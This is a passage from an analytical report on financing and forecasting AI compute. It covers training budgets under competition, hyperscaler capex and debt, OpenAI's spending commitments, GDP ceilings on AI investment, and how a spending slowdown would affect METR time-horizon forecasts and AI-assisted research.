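| Competition | too high for the industry, possibly too low for one company | too high as a guide to what companies will spend | too high if companies are racing, too low if they hold back to protect a monopoly |
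| AI that speeds up research | too low | probably too low, since AI improves no technology except AI itself | little effect on the 2.7, but later growth may be too low |
| Delays | too high | too high | too high if companies are building early for later demand |

Competition has the largest effect on a developer's budget. Suppose that ten times more compute triples gross profit, and that price competition halves the gross profit from a model of any given quality. The most profitable training budget then falls by almost three-quarters, because each extra dollar of training earns less. But competition also gives each developer a reason to spend more, since a better model takes customers from the others. These gains come at other developers' expense, so the industry as a whole may spend too much on training even if each developer's budget is sensible.

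AI that speeds up research would let training spending grow faster and still be profitable. If training methods became 9 times more efficient each year instead of 3 times, the best budget in the same example would grow almost 10-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. This assumes the developer keeps the benefit. If rivals copied the new methods within months, customers would get much of that benefit through lower prices.

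The direct cost of delays is small. An extra year of construction adds 10% to a machine's price, which reduces the best budget by about 8%. The greater danger is having to choose a machine's size years before knowing what customers will pay.

A developer can lose more by overestimating demand than by overestimating how much extra compute raises profit. Suppose it spends $69 billion a year on training with the 2030 machine, expecting a gross profit of $144 billion and expecting ten times more compute to triple that profit. If ten times more compute would only double it, the best budget was about $36 billion. The developer still earns $144 billion and has $75 billion left after paying for training, before other costs, compared with $82 billion at the best budget. If demand is instead half of what it expected at every level of quality, its gross profit is $72 billion and only $3 billion is left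 after training.

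## Checking whether the money can be raised

Even an AI supercomputer that will eventually pay for itself needs funding years before it brings in any revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have supplied most of that money so far. Their capex was $413 billion in 2025 and over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), and their guidance for full-year 2026 totals $720–740 billion.

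The 2030 machine would cost $290 billion if the trend reported by Pilz and colleagues continues, or $450 billion at $50 billion per GW. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, so the machine would take between 16 months and two years of Amazon's spending at that rate. The 2035 machine would cost $7.8 trillion or $14.4 trillion by the same two methods, which is 11 to 20 years of spending by all four companies at the 2026 rate.

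### Forecasts to 2030

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) adds Oracle and looks ahead to 2030. The rating agency Moody's also includes CoreWeave, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). JPMorgan's forecast, in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*, covers all AI-related capital spending. 李 gives Morgan Stanley's figures for the data centers of the four largest companies.

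| Forecast | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | – |
| AllianceBernstein | the four and Oracle | $768 billion | – | nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030 |
| Moody's | the four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion | – |
| Morgan Stanley | the four | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion in 2028 |
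| JPMorgan | the whole AI industry | over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | level in 2028 |

JPMorgan also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on 151 GW of data centers between 2027 and 2031. That is $46 billion per GW, in line with the site prices used here. The total averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as in 2027, so the bank is in effect forecasting no growth in annual spending over the following four years.

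Totals for the same year differ mainly because they cover different things. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from the $794 billion that analysts expect American hyperscalers to spend in 2026. It subtracts what these companies spent in 2022, because it attributes nearly all the increase since then to AI. It then adds spending by private AI companies, other listed companies and companies abroad. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The familiar $800 billion figure therefore understates the world total by about $200 billion and overstates the American total by about the same amount.

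Morgan Stanley's $917 billion is harder to explain, because it is 25% above the guidance of the same four companies. The bank's growth rates are safer to use than its dollar figures. Applying them to guidance of $730 billion gives about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.3 trillion in 2028. S&P Global Ratings, which adds SpaceX to the usual five companies, expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

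### How far past forecasts fell short

In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October their plans had risen by 14%. Analysts have had to revise their forecasts by much more. Mint reports that their average forecast for 2027 spending across the five largest companies has risen by 183% since it was first made, compared with a normal revision of 33% over the past decade. The forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

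Longer forecasts also go out of date quickly. AllianceBernstein made its estimate for 2030 at the end of May 2026. A few months later, Morgan Stanley expected four companies to reach the same level in 2028.

These errors all come from a period of rising spending, and forecasters who underestimate a boom often miss its end too, so the errors are not a good reason to raise every new forecast. Part of the increase in spending also comes from higher prices. AllianceBernstein notes that processors and memory have become more expensive, and a company that pays more for the same chips reports higher capex without getting more compute.

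### From operating cash to borrowed money

The cheapest source of money is the cash that a company's existing business brings in, and until recently it was enough. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations generated $144 billion more cash than the companies spent on property and equipment. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that in the same months of 2026 they generated $498 billion, which was only $1.3 billion more than they spent. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

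Free cash flow is operating cash minus capex. The table combines figures from IT-Online, Fitzgerald, Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. The CoreWeave data come from 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

| Company | Free cash flow, latest reported quarter | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | – |
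| Meta | negative | $13.8 billion over nine months |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | −$4.8 billion over nine months |
| Amazon | negative | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Oracle | −$5.4 billion | – |
| CoreWeave | −$5.7 billion (second quarter) | – |

The period measured makes a large difference to free cash flow. Amazon's was −$61.8 billion over nine months but −$42.4 billion over twelve, because the longer period includes the holiday quarter of 2025.

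Companies first fill the gap with bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. JPMorgan puts worldwide issuance for AI at $368 billion in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027. It expects another $90 to $100 billion in 2027 from riskier loans and from securities backed by assets such as data centers.

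The bank thinks debt markets are near their limit at that scale, so companies will have to put in $2.9 trillion of equity over the five years to 2031, mostly from their own cash flow. If the rest of the $7 trillion is debt, it comes to about $820 billion a year. JPMorgan expects bonds, riskier loans and securities to provide only about $550 billion in 2027, so banks and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, would have to supply the difference.

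Private lenders often finance a data center through a separate company that exists only to own it. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of sites in Louisiana and Texas and to rent them once they open. Other investors have to provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which they are willing to do because of the lease. Meta gets the capacity without paying the full price up front, but it has to pay rent for years.

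Ordinary debt figures exclude much of what the largest companies have committed to pay. In mid-2026 the five largest had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure and a further $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which the measure leaves out. These include $1 trillion of data center leases that have not started. Not all of the commitments are equivalent to loans, because many are orders for chips and energy that the companies will pay for over several years.

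Selling new shares is another option. AllianceBernstein reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion from investors and SpaceX $75 billion, mainly for AI.

Forecasts differ on whether the gap will close. Morgan Stanley expects the four companies' operating cash to grow from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028, while the new debt they need each year falls from $238 billion to $90 billion. But the bank also forecasts capex of $1.64 trillion in 2028, $410 billion more than operating cash. New debt would cover less than a quarter of the difference, so the forecast must assume that leases, share sales or cash reserves cover the rest. Bank of America expects free cash flow of −$163 billion in 2027, LaC News24 reports. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects a gap of $600 billion through 2028. That estimate assumes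 capex of only $1.8 trillion, and spending in 2026 and 2027 alone could nearly reach that amount.

### What OpenAI has promised to spend

Much of the cloud companies' borrowing depends on customers that lose money themselves, above all OpenAI. Published figures for its spending on compute to 2030 range from about $600 billion to $856 billion:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| about $600 billion | OpenAI's target for investors, February 2026 |
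| $614 billion | an estimate by the research firm Bernstein from disclosed contracts |
| $750 billion | press reports of a new projection, July 2026 |
| $856 billion | an OpenAI presentation for a computing deal, July 2026 |

Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the $856bn figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase since February may come from a change of definition. Hess (2026) reports the $750bn figure in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

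Bernstein's estimate comes closest to counting what OpenAI has actually signed. The largest contracts are with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and contracts generally run for five to eight years, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*. If every project goes ahead on schedule, as Bernstein assumes, OpenAI's payments would peak at $184 billion in 2031. At Morgan Stanley's rent of $23 billion per GW, that would pay for 8 GW, slightly less than the 2030 machine. So a company can already plan to rent that much capacity, although OpenAI's is spread over many sites and also has to serve its users.

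Anthropic's commitments are nearly as large, at $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Some of its agreements last 20 years, so the total isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's spending to 2030.

OpenAI expects its costs to exceed its income by $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* puts the shortfall at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, which leaves almost $200 billion for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI also expects its revenue to reach $350 billion a year in those last three years. If revenue grew more slowly, OpenAI would need to raise more from investors, or its suppliers would have to accept less money.

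Suppliers such as Oracle pay to build data centers before they collect rent on them. Oracle says it has secured all the money it needs for its OpenAI contract, including loans from vendors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets*. The company doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. Adding OpenAI's commitments to Oracle's capital spending would count the same data centers twice, once as rent and once as construction.

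### AI investment as a share of GDP

Comparing AI investment with the size of the economy gives a rough idea of how much further it could grow. Published shares range from under 1% to about 8%:

| What the share measures | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide in 2026, as a share of world GDP | 0.9% |
| AI investment located in the United States in 2026 | 1.8% |
| Worldwide capex of five American companies forecast for 2027, as a share of US GDP | 2.8% |
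| Morgan Stanley's forecast for four companies in 2027, as a share of US GDP | 4.4% |
| All American business investment in computers, related equipment and software in 2026 | about 8% |

The first two figures are from Goldman Sachs, the third from 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头还能烧多久？* and the last from AllianceBernstein. The fourth assumes that US GDP grows 4% in 2027. The third and fourth overstate the burden on the American economy because they count data centers abroad. The last includes all office laptops and accounting software, and it was already about 4% in 2016. Epoch AI uses a much narrower definition, which counts only data center construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend.

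The 1.8% figure is the best one to compare with earlier booms. Goldman Sachs expects it to reach 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and says that earlier major technology build-outs peaked at 2 to 5% of GDP. The peaks for single industries varied more widely. By common estimates, British railway construction reached 6 to 7% of GDP in 1847, and American telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1% around 2000.

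### What 5% of GDP would buy

Goldman Sachs' numbers imply a US GDP of about $32 trillion, so a ceiling of 5% of GDP would allow $1.6 trillion of AI investment a year today. If GDP grows 4% a year in current dollars, it will reach $46 trillion in 2035, and the ceiling will rise to $2.3 trillion a year.

The cost of the 2030 machine fits easily under the ceiling. Spread over two years, it would take up 8 to 12% of the spending the ceiling allows at that time. For the 2035 machine, the next table assumes two years of spending at the 2035 ceiling, or $4.6 trillion. The lower price per GW in the table is the one the trend implies for 2035.

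| Share of the country's AI investment that goes into one machine | Size at $27 billion per GW | Size at $50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 GW | 9 GW |
| 25% | 43 GW | 23 GW |
| 100% | 170 GW | 92 GW |

The United States could not pay for a 288 GW machine even if it built nothing else for AI. A 10% share for one machine is already generous, since Colossus 2 cost about 8% of a single year's American AI investment. So if 5% is a real limit, the largest machine of 2035 may be at most a few times the size of the 2030 machine.

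The limit of 5% of GDP is only a historical pattern, and British railways exceeded it. American companies can also build abroad with foreign money, and AI could make the economy larger. To keep spending of $7.8 trillion over two years within 5% of GDP, the United States would need a GDP of $78 trillion, even if all AI investment went into the machine. GDP would have to grow about 10% a year in current dollars from now until 2035, roughly twice its usual pace.

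### Whether growth will slow before 2030

Several forecasters expect spending to slow long before it reaches such a ceiling. Morgan Stanley expects growth to drop from about 60% in 2027 to 12% in 2028. JPMorgan's analysts expect that in late 2027 or early 2028, companies will forecast flat spending for the next quarter. China National Radio's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026) reports that Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, and that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centers. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's expects growth to slow in 2027 as investors look harder at returns.

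Based on Morgan Stanley's figures, the four companies' spending would reach $3.6 trillion in 2035 if it kept growing by 12% a year after 2028. The 2035 machine would cost more than two years of that spending.

The case against a slowdown rests mostly on demand. Microsoft said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. In August, the early indicators that Goldman Sachs tracks, such as chip rental prices and Asian imports of chip-making equipment, were all near the top of their range since 2022.

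This evidence is strong for 2027 but weak for 2028 and later. Executives who will not cut next year's budget have promised nothing about the year after, and rental prices are high partly because data centers are late. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 proved far too low, and those for 2028 may too. But even if demand doesn't fall, growth will slow from 60% if companies cannot add another $900 billion to their yearly spending, the increase that a second year at 60% would require.

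OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons. Such pauses could delay a supercomputer even when the money is available.

### Building past the point of profit

Companies may keep buying larger machines after the spending has stopped being profitable, because holding back can be worse for each of them. Suppose two developers each earn $30 billion a year. A larger machine costs $10 billion a year and takes $15 billion a year in profit from a rival without one. A developer that builds alone earns $35 billion and leaves its rival with $15 billion. If both build, their gains cancel out and each earns $20 billion. Each developer earns more by building, whether or not the other does, but if both build, each earns $10 billion a year less than if neither had.

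How long such a race can last depends on who pays for it. Alphabet and Meta can spend advertising profits for years. Meta's founder controls most of its votes, so other shareholders cannot force him to stop, but they can sell their shares. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, or $500 billion, in one day after its October results, according to Chittum. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason. Microsoft still pays for its data centers from operating cash, and its shares rose about 4% after its own results.

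Governments have different reasons to overbuild, such as military advantage. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could do if it spent as much on AI as on its largest past projects. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be $122 billion in the 2025 economy. Spending on the Apollo program reached 0.8%, or $244 billion.

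They assume three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80% going to hardware and price-performance improving by a factor of 1.3 each year. A 100-day run at 40% of the chips' rated speed, using 8-bit numbers, would then reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second method, which pools the AI chips that American companies are likely to buy anyway, gives 3 × 10^29. They settle on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

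Their estimate of 7.4 GW for this project looks too low because it reduces the chips' power draw to 40%, along with their speed. Chips that complete 40% of their rated operations still draw most of their full power. Without that reduction in power, the project would need about 18 GW.

The four largest companies will spend three times Apollo's yearly budget in 2026, so the government would mainly contribute its power to combine several companies' chips in one project and to put its orders for turbines and transformers first under the Defense Production Act. If the government spent Apollo's share of GDP in 2035, two years of funding would buy 15 to 27 GW. Buying the 288 GW machine in two years would cost at least 8.5% of GDP a year, more than ten times Apollo's share.

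A government could also guarantee loans to AI companies. This would cost little at first and keep lenders lending even after they began to doubt the borrowers, so it might prolong a boom more than direct spending would.

### What would make lenders stop

Some lenders have already become more cautious. After about $75 billion of extra bonds were issued in June and July 2026, the interest that some large technology companies pay above the rate on government debt rose by around 0.15 percentage points, according to 智通财经's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). That adds only $150 million a year on $100 billion of debt, and part of the increase had faded by early August. Oracle is in a weaker position, since S&P has downgraded it and its bonds trade at interest rates close to those of junk debt.

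JPMorgan's analysts think the problem is too many bonds, not borrowers' inability to pay. A more serious problem could arise if a customer such as OpenAI missed a payment or canceled a site, because lenders would have to consider who else could rent a gigawatt at the same price. IT之家 reports that the $22.4 billion in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is a maximum and that none of it is guaranteed. Moody's expects a loss of confidence to hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers first, because they depend most on outside money.

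Chips also make poor security for a loan. Suppose a lender advances $27 billion against $34 billion of new equipment, and the equipment's resale value falls by 29% a year, in line with price-performance. After two years the equipment is worth $17 billion. A borrower repaying the loan in equal yearly payments over five years at 8% interest still owes about $17 billion, so the lender is just covered. A borrower who has paid only interest still owes $27 billion, and the lender would lose $10 billion if it sold the equipment. The terms of these loans will matter because JPMorgan expects lending against AI chips to become a market of several trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

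Earlier booms ended when investors stopped supplying new money, often while construction continued. British railway share prices peaked in 1845, but construction peaked two years later because investors had already promised to pay for the lines. In 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and railway building across the country fell sharply. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber in the late 1990s, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent them money to buy equipment. When the telecoms companies could no longer raise money after 2000, many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost their loans and their customers. Oracle's use of vendor loans carries a similar risk.

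AI spending would probably also continue for a while after investors lost confidence. JPMorgan says that companies have already paid for much of 2027's construction and that the money they raise that year is for 2028. A forecaster should therefore watch new bonds and leases as well as capex, because capex may keep rising for a year after lenders pull back.

The historian John Turner, quoted in Mint, calls some of these episodes "useful bubbles", because society kept the railways and cables after investors had lost their money. An AI bust would leave less behind, because the chips, which make up most of the cost, would be worth little after five years, although the buildings and grid connections would last for decades.

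## Forecasting progress if spending stops growing

Cheaper computing and better training methods would let AI keep improving after spending levels off. The pace would depend on how fast compute still grew, how closely AI progress follows compute, and whether AI could do enough of the research to make up for the slowdown.

### Another 2,000-fold increase by 2050

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compares this decade's growth in compute with the growth that would follow if spending stayed level. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a system that ran at about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Nesov expected the Abilene site to be about 160 times as fast in 2026, which means speed grows 3.55-fold a year (160^(1/4)). If that pace lasts until 2028, the largest training systems will be about 2,000 times as fast as in 2022 (3.55^6).

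Better price-performance supplies a factor of about 1.4 of this yearly growth, and bigger budgets supply the rest. Once budgets stop rising, only the 1.4 is left, and the time needed to repeat the increase is:

years = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6

The next 2,000-fold increase would therefore take until about 2050.

A reader of the essay thinks this is too slow. He expects chip production to grow 1.3 times a year and chip efficiency 1.2 times, for a combined 1.56. Nesov reached almost the same rate by letting budgets grow a little. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 to 26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If AI budgets grew similarly, by roughly 1.1 times a year, compute would grow 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54 times a year. At 1.55 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and arrives around 2045.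 This estimate is more likely to be right, since few successful companies freeze their budgets for two decades, but it assumes that spending still grows slowly.

Both dates assume that chips keep improving, which another reader doubts. Chip makers pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stop growing, research budgets stop growing too, and each further improvement may need more research than the last. If price-performance improved only 1.2 times a year, a level budget would need 42 years for the same increase, until about 2070. Nesov replies that the trend has continued after many of its earlier causes ended, and that research paid for by this decade's boom has yet to show its full effect because chip development takes years. An improvement of 1.4 times a year is therefore a reasonable assumption up to 2035 but a much weaker one up to 2050.

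### Level and falling budgets

The growth rate of 1.4 times a year applies to the compute a company buys each year. Its total compute grows faster for a while, because the equipment it retires was bought when it spent much less. The table shows a company that doubled its spending every year until 2028. It assumes that equipment lasts five years and that price-performance keeps improving 1.4 times a year.

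| Total compute (2028 = 1) | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays level | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Spending falls by half, then stays level | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Spending falls by 90%, then stays level | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If spending stays level, the company's total compute grows almost tenfold in five years, and its growth doesn't slow to 1.4 times a year until 2033. If spending falls by half, compute still grows about fivefold. Compute stops growing only if spending collapses, and in that case it shrinks in 2033, when the company retires the large amount of hardware it bought in 2028.

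A level budget also goes further once a company has enough buildings. Nesov considers a steady state in which one AI company gets a new 5 GW system every two years for $200 billion, of which $140 billion pays for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. Later generations can move into the existing buildings, and he thinks the same funding might then slowly support 10 GW. Spending the full $200 billion on hardware would buy only about 7 GW, so reaching 10 GW also requires using the hardware for longer than two years. At a 10% return, with hardware paid off over five years and buildings over twenty, the capital charge on a 5 GW system is $44 billion a year. A budget of $100 billion a year would therefore cover about 11 GW, provided that someone has a use for the older chips in their last three years. This one-time doubling of compute is worth about two years of chip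 improvement.

An outright fall in spending would do more damage than the table suggests, because it would hit some companies harder than others. Nesov expects a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 to bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, and growth to resume in the 2030s from a lower base. The chips would still exist, so a company with cash could rent or buy them cheaply and keep training models.

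AI progress would also slow only after a delay. One reader of the essay guesses that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the machines they already have. If companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, he would expect the rate at which methods improve to take two or three years to fall by half.

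### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI that can do long tasks. They use METR's time horizons at 50% success, which measure tasks by how long skilled people need for them. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A measures how efficient the training methods are, so A × C is "effective" compute. In the second equation, more experiments improve methods faster, but if β is positive, each percentage gain becomes harder as methods get better.

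Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Growth rates here are measured in doublings per year, so compute that quadruples each year has twice the growth rate of compute that doubles each year.

From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. In this model, that requires each 1% increase in effective compute to raise the time horizon by the same percentage, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 0.454%. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then:

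growth rate of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The ratio λ/β is assumed to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, methods improve by a factor of 4^0.95 = 3.7 and effective compute grows by a factor of 15. The time horizon then grows by a factor of 15^0.454 = 3.4 a year, doubling about every seven months, as METR originally measured. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon's doubling time becomes almost 14 months.

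To test whether the percentage is constant, they followed Ho and colleagues in comparing models of different sizes within a family, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little data for their size. With this slope, ten times more compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, whereas the ability scores of Ho and colleagues imply a factor of four.

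The test provides modest support for the formula. It covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models. If the flattening is real, more compute will increase horizons by less than the formula predicts.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projection of September 2025, in which compute keeps growing at its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight. In a version of the model with the flattening built in, the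 delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

### What the measurements of 2026 change

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the forecast assumed. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Since May 2026, METR has warned in its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

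Suppose the best model of May 2026 had a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. AI would get there in early 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, and in mid-2027 if each takes 131 days. Both dates fall at or before the start of the slowdown in OpenAI's old projection, so most of the four-year delay disappears. A slowdown would still delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks or to succeed more often.

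OpenAI's larger spending plans matter less. If the rise from about $600 billion to $856 billion increased compute by 43% in every year, the time horizon would be 37% longer under the formula, which is about two months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The plans would have a larger effect if they postponed the slowdown. If growth is going to halve, each year of delay adds half a year of progress, measured at the old rate.

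The faster trend, a 131-day doubling time, is also a problem for the formula. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would require methods to improve about 18-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. Either methods have improved that fast, or compute now lengthens time horizons more than it did in the Llama and Qwen families, which predate reasoning models. The formula's forecasts after 2030 differ greatly depending on which explanation is right, because slower compute growth slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute.

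Part of the acceleration in time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so its successors started in the easier range. But the horizon also doubled about every 113 days above that range, rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 within nine months of 2025.

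The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date of a milestone by about five months if horizons double every 131 days.

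AI's performance on work inside AI companies gives a much lower starting point. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that benchmarks imply a length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's own specialists may be up to ten times as quick. Still, most jobs resemble the messy work inside companies more than METR's self-contained tasks.

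Starting from 16-minute tasks in October 2026, AI would need 9.3 doublings in task length to complete month-long tasks with 80% success. At 196 days per doubling, it would reach that point in late 2031. If the growth rate in task length halved in mid-2030, the date would slip to early 2033. On this measure, a slowdown after 2030 would still delay a capability employers care about.

### AI research as a substitute for compute

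The weakest point of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is the assumption that compute alone limits experiments, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. If AI systems can find better training methods with a fixed amount of compute, progress could continue at its old pace.

Their appendix relaxes the assumption for human staff. If researchers' labor contributes two-thirds of the input to new methods and staff grows 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from 4 to 2 times a year, effective research labor, including AI's contribution, would have to grow almost 7 times a year to keep time horizons on trend. That is demanding, and the equation may understate the difficulty because it lets labor replace compute without limit, while in practice researchers need chips to test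 their ideas.

The best evidence that AI can do this comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used company data that outsiders had not seen before. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been until October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors).

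METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so the finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up does not show what would happen if growth slowed. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

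OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its update of November 2026, reports rapid gains from a lower level. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. A company with a flat budget gains about that much compute from one year of better chips. The answers are opinions about a short period, but they measure how much compute researchers would trade for AI labor more directly than any benchmark does.

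AI labor uses compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to take the capacity for AI labor from training, experiments or customers.

Other evidence suggests that AI still does badly at the parts of research that are hardest to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI development. The models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company with little spare compute depends on choosing the right experiments, which takes the kind of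 judgment the models lacked.

METR also found weak results for AI when it compared the cost of research by AI and by people. Six models had up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. The best two gained 1% and 1.5%, The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric*. People had needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Human researchers became the cheaper choice once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300. Newer models may do better, and the volunteers' work had left few easy improvements.

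Anthropic's speed-up may also have causes other than AI. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR had better access to the company's data, so its estimate deserves more weight for Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

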